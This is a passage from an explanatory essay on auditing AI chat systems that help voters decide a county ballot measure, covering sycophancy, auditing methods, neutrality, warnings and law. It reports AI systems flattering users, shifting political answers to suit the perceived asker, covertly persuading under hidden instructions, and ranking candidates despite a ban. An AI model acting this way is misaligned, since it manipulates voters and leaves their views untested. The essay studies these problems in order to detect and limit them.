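A system can also fail a voter by leaving her views unchallenged. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, praise her or avoid challenging her. Developers don't always intend it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic".

Suppose a voter who has never thought about storm drains says, "I guess $200 million sounds like a lot." The system replies that this is a thoughtful concern and that many careful people share it. She now has an opinion, a reason for it and some praise for holding it, so she may not look any further. If she had thought of last winter's flood first, the system would have praised her for caring about her neighbours, and she might have decided to vote yes. On Zaller and Feldman's account, which consideration comes to mind first is partly chance, so a sycophantic system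 could make her vote depend partly on chance too.

This differs from what happened to Petra, who received compliments that all encouraged her towards yes. Sycophancy doesn't push everyone towards the same view, so its effects might largely cancel out across a county, and the overall result could look fair. But each voter would still have missed the help she came for. The harm is greatest for people with unformed preferences, because someone with a settled view has less to lose from hearing it praised.

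Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy in 98 per cent of the non-directive conversations, compared with 87 per cent of those in which the model had a position. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the transcripts and counted a conversation as sycophantic if it showed at least two signs, such as five or more instances of strong praise or a habit of dropping objections when the user resisted. Its classifications matched a human researcher's on 18 of 19 test transcripts. A ten-minute chat can meet this threshold fairly easily, so the figure doesn't mean that the model simply gave in to nearly everyone. These same conversations moved people towards one side, and a model can praise what someone says while leading them away from it.

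Sycophancy had no detectable connection with how far people's opinions moved, but the evidence is thin. By the researchers' percentages, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, and only about three of those were non-directive, which leaves few to compare with the rest. Plausible effects range from about −0.5 to +0.4 points, which includes effects as large as the whole non-directive shift.

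Movement is also the wrong thing to measure if the worry is that people settle too early. It doesn't distinguish a voter who kept her view after thinking about a good objection from one who kept hers only because she never heard it.

### What users can and can't report

When people in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment were asked how persuasive a conversation had been, their answers seem to have reflected how agreeable the model was more than how far it changed their views. On scales from 0 to 10, people in sycophantic conversations rated the model's arguments 2.7 points closer to their own beliefs and the conversation 1.7 points more persuasive. They also felt more positive afterwards. Sycophancy was not randomly assigned, so part of the link could be due to friendly users drawing friendlier replies.

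The researchers assigned people to the three groups at random, so comparing the groups avoids that weakness. People found the conversation about equally persuasive whichever position the model had, although the model arguing that feminism had not gone far enough moved them more than twice as far as the other two did. Across the three groups, 63 per cent said the AI had supported their view, even though in nearly two-thirds of the conversations the researchers had assigned it a position without regard to what the user thought.

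People do notice influence to some extent. The stealth group in Velez and colleagues' experiment rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and was less inclined to keep using it, but trusted it no less. A difference that small can be detected only by averaging over many people and comparing them with a group that used an unslanted version, so a county couldn't use it to identify which residents the chatbot had influenced.

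Noticing the influence doesn't necessarily protect people from it. People who had the open conversation about basic income were far more likely than the stealth group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet their views moved about ten times as far. This gives some reason to doubt that warning users will be enough.

A county therefore shouldn't treat high satisfaction, or a majority who say nobody pushed them, as evidence that its system doesn't steer people. Using such ratings to choose between two versions of a system could make the problem worse, because the more sycophantic version would probably score higher.

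Specific complaints are more useful than ratings because someone can check them. If Hamid reports that the system never mentioned the state grant, the county can confirm this in the transcript. But he first has to learn about the grant from somewhere else, and Petra, who enjoyed her conversation, will probably give it full marks.

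## Testing a system for steering

If residents can't reliably report that a system has shifted their views, the county has to find out some other way. An auditor could begin with cheap tests that need no residents, then run experiments on a few thousand people, and finally compare the results with those of a process the county already trusts. The tests without residents should come first because they can catch an obviously slanted system before anyone uses it.

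### Auditing the answers

The easiest test is to ask the system political questions and see which side its answers favour. Researchers have done this for years, mostly with questionnaires written for people, and have usually found that language models lean left. Work from 2026 shows that the size of the lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the auditor asks.

The political lean that a test finds can depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. This fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the person claimed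 to be a progressive Democrat. The researchers also asked the models to guess who was asking when the person had not said, and 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the most divisive questions, the models predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. Part of the lean that auditors measure may therefore be sycophancy towards the auditor, and a conservative resident who mentions her politics may get quite different answers from those the auditor saw.

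The result of a steering test also depends on which questions it uses. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and they tended to agree most with left-wing parties. It then asked nine leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, using the short official summary of each. One refused to answer nearly all of them. Most of the other eight agreed most with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Grok voted yes only 3 times and Mistral only 8 times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A test of left-right bias would miss this tendency to reject change, which matters a good deal if a county is asking residents whether to borrow $200 million for new drains.

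Even an auditor who means to ask a neutral question can tilt the answer. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two sets of supposedly neutral prompts on six topics. One set slotted standard phrases into templates, and the other used more natural messages written by a language model. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were 0.48 points from neutral on average with the templates and 0.07 with the natural messages. The gap was largest on climate change, where answers to requests for information leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with the templates and 0.39 with the natural messages. The template phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" had apparently implied that the problem was serious. Chalkidis also warns that an average of zero may come from balanced answers or from slanted ones that cancel out, so an auditor has to check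 the spread of individual answers.

A model's slant may also depend on the language it writes in. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and about 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12 per cent, though some of the language effect may come from how the researchers translated the prompts. But only 12 per cent of the total variation was systematic. The rest was between answers to the ten differently worded prompts that each model received on the same topic in the same language, so testers can learn very little about a model from a single answer.

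These audits can find patterns that hold when the method changes, though they can't assign a model one political position. Amayuelas and colleagues also compared each model's passages for and against the same proposal, and an AI judge rated 14.5 per cent of the pairs as uneven. The uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, and in all 11 models they mostly favoured the passage for the proposal. Two other AI judges disagreed about how many pairs were uneven but agreed on the topics and the direction. A county should take a pattern like this seriously and shouldn't expect to fix it by switching models.

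The most useful audit for the county would cover its own ballot measure. The auditor could take 20 questions about the drains from real residents and ask each one in both English and Spanish, each time as a conservative, as a progressive and with no stated politics. That makes 120 conversations, few enough to repeat the test several times. If the system brings up the cost more often with conservatives, or makes a stronger case for the drains in one language, the county can try to correct the difference. A clean result would show only that the answers look balanced, which was also true of Colin's conversation.

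### Randomising what shouldn't matter

To detect what happened to Colin, the auditor needs to test the system with people. She writes two versions of the conversation that differ only in a feature that should not matter, such as whether flooding or cost is discussed last. She then randomly assigns residents to the versions and compares their final views.

Say 1,000 residents use each version. Support for the measure is 58 per cent among those who hear about flooding last and 49 per cent among those who hear about cost last, a gap of 9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval around it is

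0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) = 0.09 ± 0.044,

or about 4.6 to 13.4 points. If the order made no difference, a gap this large would be very unlikely.

The auditor doesn't need to know what anyone really wanted. Because she assigned people at random, the two groups were alike at the start, apart from chance differences that the interval allows for. If residents had gone only by the facts and their own reasons, both groups would have ended up with about the same level of support. The order changed the result, whether the county's true opinion was 58 per cent, 49 per cent or something else, and even if many residents had no opinion before the conversation.

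A gap of 9 points means the order decided the answers of at least 9 per cent of residents, give or take the sampling error. The real share could be much higher, because some people may respond to the order in the opposite way. If hearing about flooding last turns 20 per cent of people towards yes and 11 per cent towards no, the gap is still 9 points. Judging by the two totals alone, the share could be as high as 93 per cent.

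A test that finds no gap between versions may have missed one. With 1,000 people in each version, the auditor would usually miss a real difference of 3 points, which is enough to decide a close vote. She would need about 4,400 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it. She should report the confidence interval for the difference rather than a pass or a fail.

She can at least test several features on the same people. If she independently randomises the order, the opening question and the choice between "loan" and "borrowing", she will have eight versions but can still use all 2,000 residents to test each feature. Testing many features also produces false alarms. If she tests 20 features that have no effect, about one will still show a gap whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero, so she should repeat any surprising result with new people.

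The test misses any bias that all the versions share. If none of them mentions the state grant, residents won't hear the argument that Hamid missed, and the auditor will find no gap. The test also misses compliments like Petra's if every version gives them. Having both campaigns check the versions for omissions would help. Running the versions on different language models would help less, since the models seem to have some of the same biases.

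### Comparing with a control group

An auditor can detect a bias common to every version by comparing users of the system with people who never used it. The comparison group still needs a chatbot conversation, because talking to any chatbot for ten minutes might affect people's answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject.

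The county could add a group who spend the same ten minutes reading its official leaflet. Suppose support is 50 per cent after a chat about travel, 56 per cent after reading the leaflet and 62 per cent after using the system. The facts in the leaflet could account for about half of the system's effect. The auditor would then have to find out whether the other six points came from better explanations, from facts the leaflet left out, or from steering.

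She also has to report change in two ways. The net shift is the average change, taking direction into account, so opposite movements cancel out. Individual movement is the average distance people moved, regardless of direction. Here is how the two might differ when residents rate the measure from 0 to 10 before and after.

| Group of 1,000 | Up one point | Down one point | Unchanged | Net shift | Individual movement |
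|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County's system | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chat about travel | 150 | 150 | 700 | 0 | 0.3 |

Judged by net shift alone, the system has no effect, though it has clearly unsettled many people's answers. Individual movement alone would also mislead, because it would still be 0.8 if 800 people had all moved up a point, which would be a large push towards yes. Both measures have to be compared with the control group because answers drift even without the system, and that drift accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 points in this example.

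The auditor should also break the movement down by where people started. If the 400 who moved up already supported the drains and the 400 who moved down already opposed them, the system has driven residents apart, perhaps by agreeing with everyone. If it was the other way round, the system has brought them closer together, with the same net shift of zero.

### Finding out what in the conversation did it

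Once the county knows that its system moves people, it will want to know which part of the conversation is responsible. Random assignment doesn't settle this, as Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*. They imagine an experiment on whether rudeness changes people's attitudes to democratic institutions. A chatbot is told to be uncivil, but a therapist calms it down and has a fairly polite conversation, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange gets steadily worse. The researcher put both people in the uncivil group, but how much incivility each experienced depended on their own personality, which may also affect what they think of democracy.

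The experiment therefore measures the effect of assignment,

E[Y(z) − Y(z′)],

where Y(z) is the view a person would end up with in condition z, and E is the average over everyone. This is different from the effect of incivility, or of anything else in the conversation.

An auditor who only searched the transcripts could easily see steering where there was none. Suppose 500 residents live on streets that flood and 500 on higher ground, and nothing the system says affects their views. On the streets that flood, 80 per cent support the drains, and flood damage comes up in 90 per cent of conversations because residents mention it. On higher ground, 40 per cent support the drains, and flood damage comes up in 30 per cent of conversations. Of the 600 people whose conversations covered flood damage, 420 support the drains, or 70 per cent. Of the other 400, 180 do, or 45 per cent. Talking about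 flood damage appears to raise support by 25 points, but the whole difference comes from where residents live.

Fresh and Shin suggest randomising closer to the part of the conversation that interests the researcher. Whenever a resident first asks about cost, for example, the system could choose at random between giving the $90 figure alone and adding what flood clean-ups cost. The auditor can then estimate

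E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′)],

where h is the conversation up to that point, and a and a′ are the two replies. The result applies only to conversations in which somebody asks about cost. The same words may also mean different things in different conversations. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissive replies.

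Any reply also has several features at once, so the auditor may still not know which of them mattered. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared AI with elite debaters. The AI moved people 4.1 points further than debaters who had practised against it, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Because they imposed both limits together, we can't tell how much of the advantage was due to speed and how much to length.

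If the county only has to decide whether to launch the system, it needs to measure the effect of assignment, because launching means offering residents the whole conversation. But the system has to stay the same throughout the test. If the developer updates the model halfway through, or the system learns from earlier residents which arguments work, the result will be an average over several systems.

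### Comparing with deliberation

A control group shows how much a system changes people's opinions, but not whether the change is acceptable. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging the change against how opinions shift when citizens study and discuss an issue in a deliberative poll. If an AI changes opinions similarly, the paper treats this as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable. People who want opinion on taxes to move in different directions might still agree that deliberation is a fair way to change it.

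Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects that included taxes, energy, voting rules and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models that discussed policy had no instruction except to keep their name and maker secret, so the experiment tested their ordinary behaviour.

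The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Of the people who discussed policy, 44 per cent said the model had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These figures measure individual movement, so they include drift.

To compare the AI conversations with deliberation, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the net shift on each proposal. Proposals that had gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the AI conversations. The relationship was statistically significant for both sets of questions and held within each political party. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the policies probably caused it.

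Polarisation did not follow the same pattern. In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which was not a detectable change. The overall spread of opinion had shrunk in the deliberative polls but grew slightly after the AI conversations, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models may have been sycophantic, whereas people with opposing views would have argued back.

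The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This fits with the evidence that users' ratings are a poor guide to influence. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so moderate differences in their effects could have gone unnoticed.

### Does resembling deliberation make influence acceptable?

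The benchmark's main premise is open to doubt, because people trust deliberative polls for how participants reach their views, and a system could produce the same average shifts by other means. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms, and say that developers should not train models to score well on the benchmark.

A correlation also can't detect some kinds of steering. Suppose deliberation raised support for three proposals by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points, and conversations with a model raised it by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The correlation is perfect, but the model has pushed people half a point further towards yes on every proposal. Tripling every shift would also leave the correlation unchanged. An auditor should therefore compare the sizes of the shifts as well as their pattern. Even then, averages don't show whether the right individuals moved.

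The researchers acknowledge that deliberation is not a neutral standard, because experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. If those experts share a bias with the texts that models learn from, that bias could look like success. The researchers add that the standard comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American. Deliberative polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration.

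Their last reservation is that a model might do better than deliberation. It could tell people an important fact that the poll's participants never heard, and so move their views in the opposite direction from the poll. The model would then score worse on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, which seems the best use of the benchmark. An auditor who finds a mismatch has a reason to read the transcripts, though a match is still mildly reassuring.

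Nobody is likely to have held a deliberative poll on the county's drains, so a single local measure may have nothing to be compared with. The county could hold its own poll with a few hundred residents. This would be expensive, but it would show roughly what people conclude after discussion. With one comparison rather than 65, the county could detect a large discrepancy but not a pattern.

### Asking again later

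*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated conversations between people and AI, was partly a response to studies that measure opinions only once, right after a single conversation. A county cares more about what residents think when they vote, so the auditor should ask residents for their views again around election day, without another AI conversation in between.

How much of an effect lasts seems to vary a lot. The persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025 and the effect of Velez and colleagues' slanted social media chats both faded considerably within a month. In an experiment with roughly 50 people, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement had not faded after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result for 400 people.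 AI-led reflection increased their intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong, by 0.187 points compared with a control group, both immediately and 14 days later.

A person can keep a view that isn't their own or lose a well-founded one, as Ruth might if she forgot the $90 figure, so the auditor should repeat the randomised comparison at the follow-up. If support is still 57 per cent in one group and 50 in the other, the order is still affecting what residents think. If the gap has closed, the effect has worn off, though it may have influenced any vote held in the meantime. The auditor also needs to check that similar numbers of residents from each group answer the follow-up, because those who felt pushed may be less willing to take part again.

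The follow-up is also the time to ask whether people still endorse their views. The disclosure test needs a specific account, which the randomised comparison provides. The auditor can tell Colin how support differed between the two orders and ask whether he wants to keep his answer, change it or call himself undecided.

To see what difference the explanation makes, the auditor would give it to a random half of each group and tell the other half only that they had taken part in a study. Suppose the gap between the two versions is 7 points without the explanation and 1 point with it. That would suggest that many of the people swayed by the order did not want to keep their new view. But with 500 people in each of the four resulting groups, the margin of error on that 6-point difference is almost 9 points. She would need several thousand residents to be reasonably sure the difference was real,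 and a small county may not have that many willing participants.

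## Whether a system can be neutral enough

An auditor can measure how much the county's system changes people's views, but someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable. Many designers would avoid that decision by promising a neutral system. But a system can be neutral in its aim, its content or its effect without being neutral in the other two.

### Aim, content and effect

A system has a neutral aim if the people who run it have no preferred outcome. Its content is neutral if the material it presents is balanced, under whichever rule of balance the county has adopted. Its effect is neutral if it has no influence on the result. Here are three systems for the storm drain measure, each neutral in only one way:

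- **Aim:** The county doesn't mind how residents vote. But its language model leaves out the state grant, as it did in Hamid's conversation, and support for the loan rises.
- **Content:** The county treasurer wants the loan. He knows from an audit that support is higher when residents hear about flooding last, so he puts flooding last. Residents still hear the same balanced arguments.
- **Effect:** The yes campaign runs a chatbot that gives only its own side. Residents see the campaign's logo, ignore the arguments and vote as they would have anyway.

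Arguments about whether AI is neutral often confuse the developer's aims with the system's effects. A developer may insist that the company has no political agenda, while a critic replies that a citizen changed his vote because of the order in which he heard the arguments, and both can be right.

### An argument that neutrality is impossible

Colin's case suggests a more general argument:

1. Some citizens have no settled view on a measure.
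2. What they say about it depends partly on how someone asks them.
3. Every dialogue has to ask in some way.
4. A dialogue is neutral only if it leaves the result untouched.
5. So no dialogue is neutral for these citizens.

Some citizens almost certainly have no settled view on a subject like storm drains, because they have never thought about it. This can be true even if the measurement-error school is right that people's general leanings are steadier than their answers to single questions.

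There is also good evidence that how a question is asked affects what such people say, though not every change matters. Replacing "loan" with "borrowing" might not change the answers, even if reordering the arguments does. A system can also let people say they have no view, as Bishop's group did when asking about the fictitious act.

Every dialogue has to word its questions somehow, and the county can't avoid this by staying silent, because the ballot question has to be worded too. But the county can vary how it asks. If a random half of residents hear about flooding last and the other half hear about cost last, the order gives neither campaign an advantage over the other. This makes the overall result fairer, but it doesn't protect Colin from the influence of the one order he hears.

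The weakest premise is that a neutral dialogue must not change the result. Like the fidelity standard, that requirement would have left Ruth's mistake about her taxes uncorrected, and a voter who starts with no view has no earlier answer to protect. We could compare her answer with the vote she would have cast without the conversation, but that vote might have depended on the wording of the ballot or a sign in a neighbour's garden, so it isn't necessarily a neutral baseline.

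The premise also rules out too much, because newspapers, schools and a neighbour's stories about the last flood all affect how people vote. If none of them is neutral, we can no longer use the word to distinguish Ruth's conversation from Petra's. It is more useful to require that features which shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments, don't systematically favour one side. A system can come close to meeting this requirement, and an auditor can check how close.

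Part of the argument still holds. Any fair conversation may influence a voter as finely balanced as Colin, so the county can't honestly promise every resident that the system had no effect on her answer. Someone also has to decide which features of the conversation shouldn't affect a voter's answer. Most people would include the order of the arguments, but they may disagree about whether the system should ask a voter to think about Nell's street as well as her own. Supporters of the drains would call Nell's street relevant, while opponents might say the question pushes voters towards yes.

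### Eight approximations to neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different premises. It defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives several reasons why no system can achieve it. The ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. People with biases produce and select the training data, and a model that is balanced on average may still give a particular person a slanted answer.

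The point about the middle is a useful warning for designers of Socratic dialogues, because these dialogues tend to moderate people's views. Fisher and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that nobody can verify neutrality because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Randomised experiments can measure consequences, within a margin of error, even if a designer's intentions stay hidden.

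They don't recommend giving up. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, and accept that each has a cost.

| Applies to | Technique | What the system would do about the drains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Decline to discuss the measure | The voter gets no help |
| One answer | Avoidance | Give a related fact, such as current spending on drains | The fact may sound like approval of current spending |
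| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Give a slanted answer and label it as slanted | The answer may still influence her |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | Answer everyone alike, whatever their politics | The answer may not fit her needs |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | Share the user's own slant | It may reinforce what she already thinks |
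| Whole system | System transparency | Publish the system's known slants | The slants remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Compete with systems that have other slants | Contradictory answers may confuse her |

Reflective neutrality, which matches the user's slant, seems the worst choice for a civic system. Someone who hasn't formed a preference has no slant to match, so the system would probably agree with the first thing she said. Reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality suit the task better, and a system could combine them.

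But pluralism requires deciding whether a question has more than one reasonable answer, and either decision is a political judgement. Fisher and colleagues tested several models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought a model should simply answer these questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69 per cent of them and avoided another 17 per cent.

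The best reply to Fisher and colleagues starts from their concession that a system may be able to achieve neutrality of justification, meaning the reasons for its design don't assume that one idea of the good life is better than another. This still relies on values such as tolerance, but that is a less serious problem than it sounds. A football referee is not neutral about the rules, and a correct decision can change the score, yet we can still tell a neutral referee from one who has taken a bribe.

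A county could similarly require a reason for each design choice that both campaigns could accept before they knew which side the choice would help. It could accept "we vary the order because neither order has a better claim", but not "we put flooding last because the county needs new drains". Fisher and colleagues' arguments are strong against a promise of perfectly balanced content or of no effect, but they don't rule out this more modest standard. Good reasons are still not enough, because a designer can have them and fail to notice how the system affects people.

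### Compared with what?

If a county offers no system, its residents will still be influenced by the campaigns and by each other, and many will consult a commercial chatbot. About half of American adults use one, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Offering no system would also leave Ruth with the wrong tax figure.

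The closest equivalent to an AI conversation is probably a discussion with a human moderator, who also asks questions and decides what to bring up next. Opinion polls are less similar because, although their wording also affects answers, pollsters don't follow up on what someone says. Campaign messages are too low a standard, because voters know they are one-sided and expect better of a system that offers to help them decide.

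*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) found that moderators can have a large influence. The 107 students in a politics course at Yale University discussed their coursework in 24 small groups, each with a moderator, and then voted on it. The vote was binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. They first had to choose between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long. Some moderators stayed neutral. Others were randomly assigned to read out three short statements in favour of one option, and to nod or shake their heads as the students spoke.

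With a neutral moderator, 83 per cent of students voted for the three short papers and 17 per cent for the long paper. Support for the short papers was 14 points higher when the moderator argued for them. Support for the long paper more than doubled, rising by 20.5 points, when the moderator argued for it. The 14-point effect could more easily be due to chance than the 20.5-point one, partly because the short papers had little room to gain. In a second vote, about exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option cut support for the popular one by about 20 points, though the earlier discussion may have affected this result.

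The moderators complained of feeling paralysed by the script, so a moderator who could speak freely might have more influence. One of the researchers had watched moderators at budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt, shout at and threaten participants. Spada and Vreeland also cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' answers.

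It would be odd to reject an AI system that has less influence than moderators like these, but a county should expect more than that. A civic system should aim to do about as well as a good neutral moderator, at least in a single conversation. Deliberative polls use moderators who keep their opinions to themselves, and one study that Spada and Vreeland review found no robust difference in policy views between groups with active neutral moderators and groups with passive ones.

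### One model and many voters

There is a reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than any single moderator, which is that one model may talk to everyone. Suppose 1,000 moderators each speak to 100 residents. Each moderator typically shifts about five votes, but some push towards yes and others towards no, independently of one another. Their influence then mostly cancels out, leaving a typical net shift of

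5 × √1,000 ≈ 158 votes out of 100,000.

If a single model instead talks to all 100,000 residents and moves one vote in every hundred, always towards yes, it shifts 1,000 votes. That is about six times as many, although the model has a fifth as much influence on each group of 100 as a typical moderator.

The calculation slightly favours human moderators, because they may have similar politics to one another. If the county recruits them all from one university, their biases may add up rather than cancel out. A model is also easier to test and correct. An auditor can run thousands of conversations with it, and a developer can change its behaviour for everyone at once. But this central control makes the result easier to slant, because someone needs to corrupt only one system instead of 1,000 people.

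The standard should be stricter when more people use the system and when the vote is likely to be close. If 30 per cent of voters use it and it raises support for yes among them by 3 percentage points, total support for yes rises by 0.9 points. The lead of yes over no grows by 1.8 points, because each voter who switches also takes a vote from no. That could decide a close vote. A shift of that size might make no difference in a consultation, where officials read the reasons as well as the totals.

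### Warning people

If some influence is unavoidable, the county could warn residents about it. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the right warning can reduce the effect of deliberate persuasion by about half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and had instructions to hide its purpose. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

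| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Those who saw the instructions learned the chatbot's goal, and afterwards reported arguing back more.

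People may not need to know an AI system's specific purpose to be less swayed by it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Some read a general warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Others were also told which side the model would take. Overall, the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). Naming the side had no detectable additional effect, and the warnings did not noticeably reduce people's trust in AI in general.

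In all three experiments, the researchers had told the model to persuade people. A county's system would have no such instruction, and its slant might come from training that nobody intended to be political. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that warnings work as well in that case. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but didn't detectably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

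These conversations were not about politics, but the difference between the results makes sense. Someone who knows that a speaker wants to persuade her can look for counterarguments. It is less obvious what she can do about a chatbot that agrees too much, especially if she thinks it is right about her. Petra might read a warning about flattery and still believe her questions were unusually thoughtful.

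Halving the influence isn't always an improvement, because a warning might lead Ruth to dismiss the $90 figure along with any slanted arguments. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical. Instead of saying "AI can be biased", a county could give a more useful notice based on its own tests, such as "People who used this system ended up six points more favourable to the loan than people who read our leaflet." Residents might still overcorrect, and some of those six points could come from better explanations.

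### Competing systems, public control and bans

Another remedy is to let people choose among systems with different slants, as they choose among newspapers. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe each system's leanings on economic, social and other issues. But voters with no view have little basis for choosing a slant, and those with firm views may choose a system that agrees with them. The choice may also be narrow, because the six models compared with deliberative polls influenced people in similar ways.

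In a better version for a ballot measure, each campaign could supply its own system, and every resident could use both as well as the county's. Each campaign would have a strong reason to mention what the other left out, so Hamid would probably hear about the grant. But residents would need time for three conversations about storm drains.

Publishing the county system's instructions would let both campaigns look for loaded questions. But GPT-4o moved people's views of feminism even when its instructions gave it no position, so outsiders would need to see conversations as well. These contain people's political opinions, so the county should ask for consent, remove names and let independent auditors see a sample rather than publish them all.

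If a public body controls the system, an independent election office would be a safer choice than the county council, which may want the loan since it put the measure on the ballot. The office would be safer still if both campaigns could inspect the system and object to changes.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions and using them instead to help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account. On this view, it is acceptable for a system to help a voter think before she fills in her ballot, but not to vote for her. This limit protects her right to the final decision, but it doesn't remove steering, because whatever influenced her in the conversation may still influence her vote.

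Brazil's ban on voting tips also bars chatbots from favouring candidates or prioritising information about particular ones, according to Courthouse News. But AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that the rules set no specific penalties, and three leading chatbots were still ranking candidates weeks later. Even perfect compliance with a ban on recommendations would leave much of the problem unsolved, since Petra, Hamid and Colin all changed their votes without the system ever recommending a candidate.

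### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act does not require political neutrality. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, but only when the system uses one of these techniques. Colin's conversation would almost certainly be legal, and Petra's probably would be too if nobody had designed the compliments to influence her. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Roughly the same disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

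A US rule does mention neutrality, but it covers only AI that the federal government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires these language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. Because of the word "intentionally", the standard is mainly about what developers mean to do, so a model with an accidental slant could meet it.

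The White House budget office (OMB) put the order into practice with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo gave agencies until March 2026 to write the two principles into their purchasing rules. It also suggests that agencies may ask for the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of a model's answers to pairs of political prompts. Those tests concern content, so the memo goes somewhat further than the order. The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance in October 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

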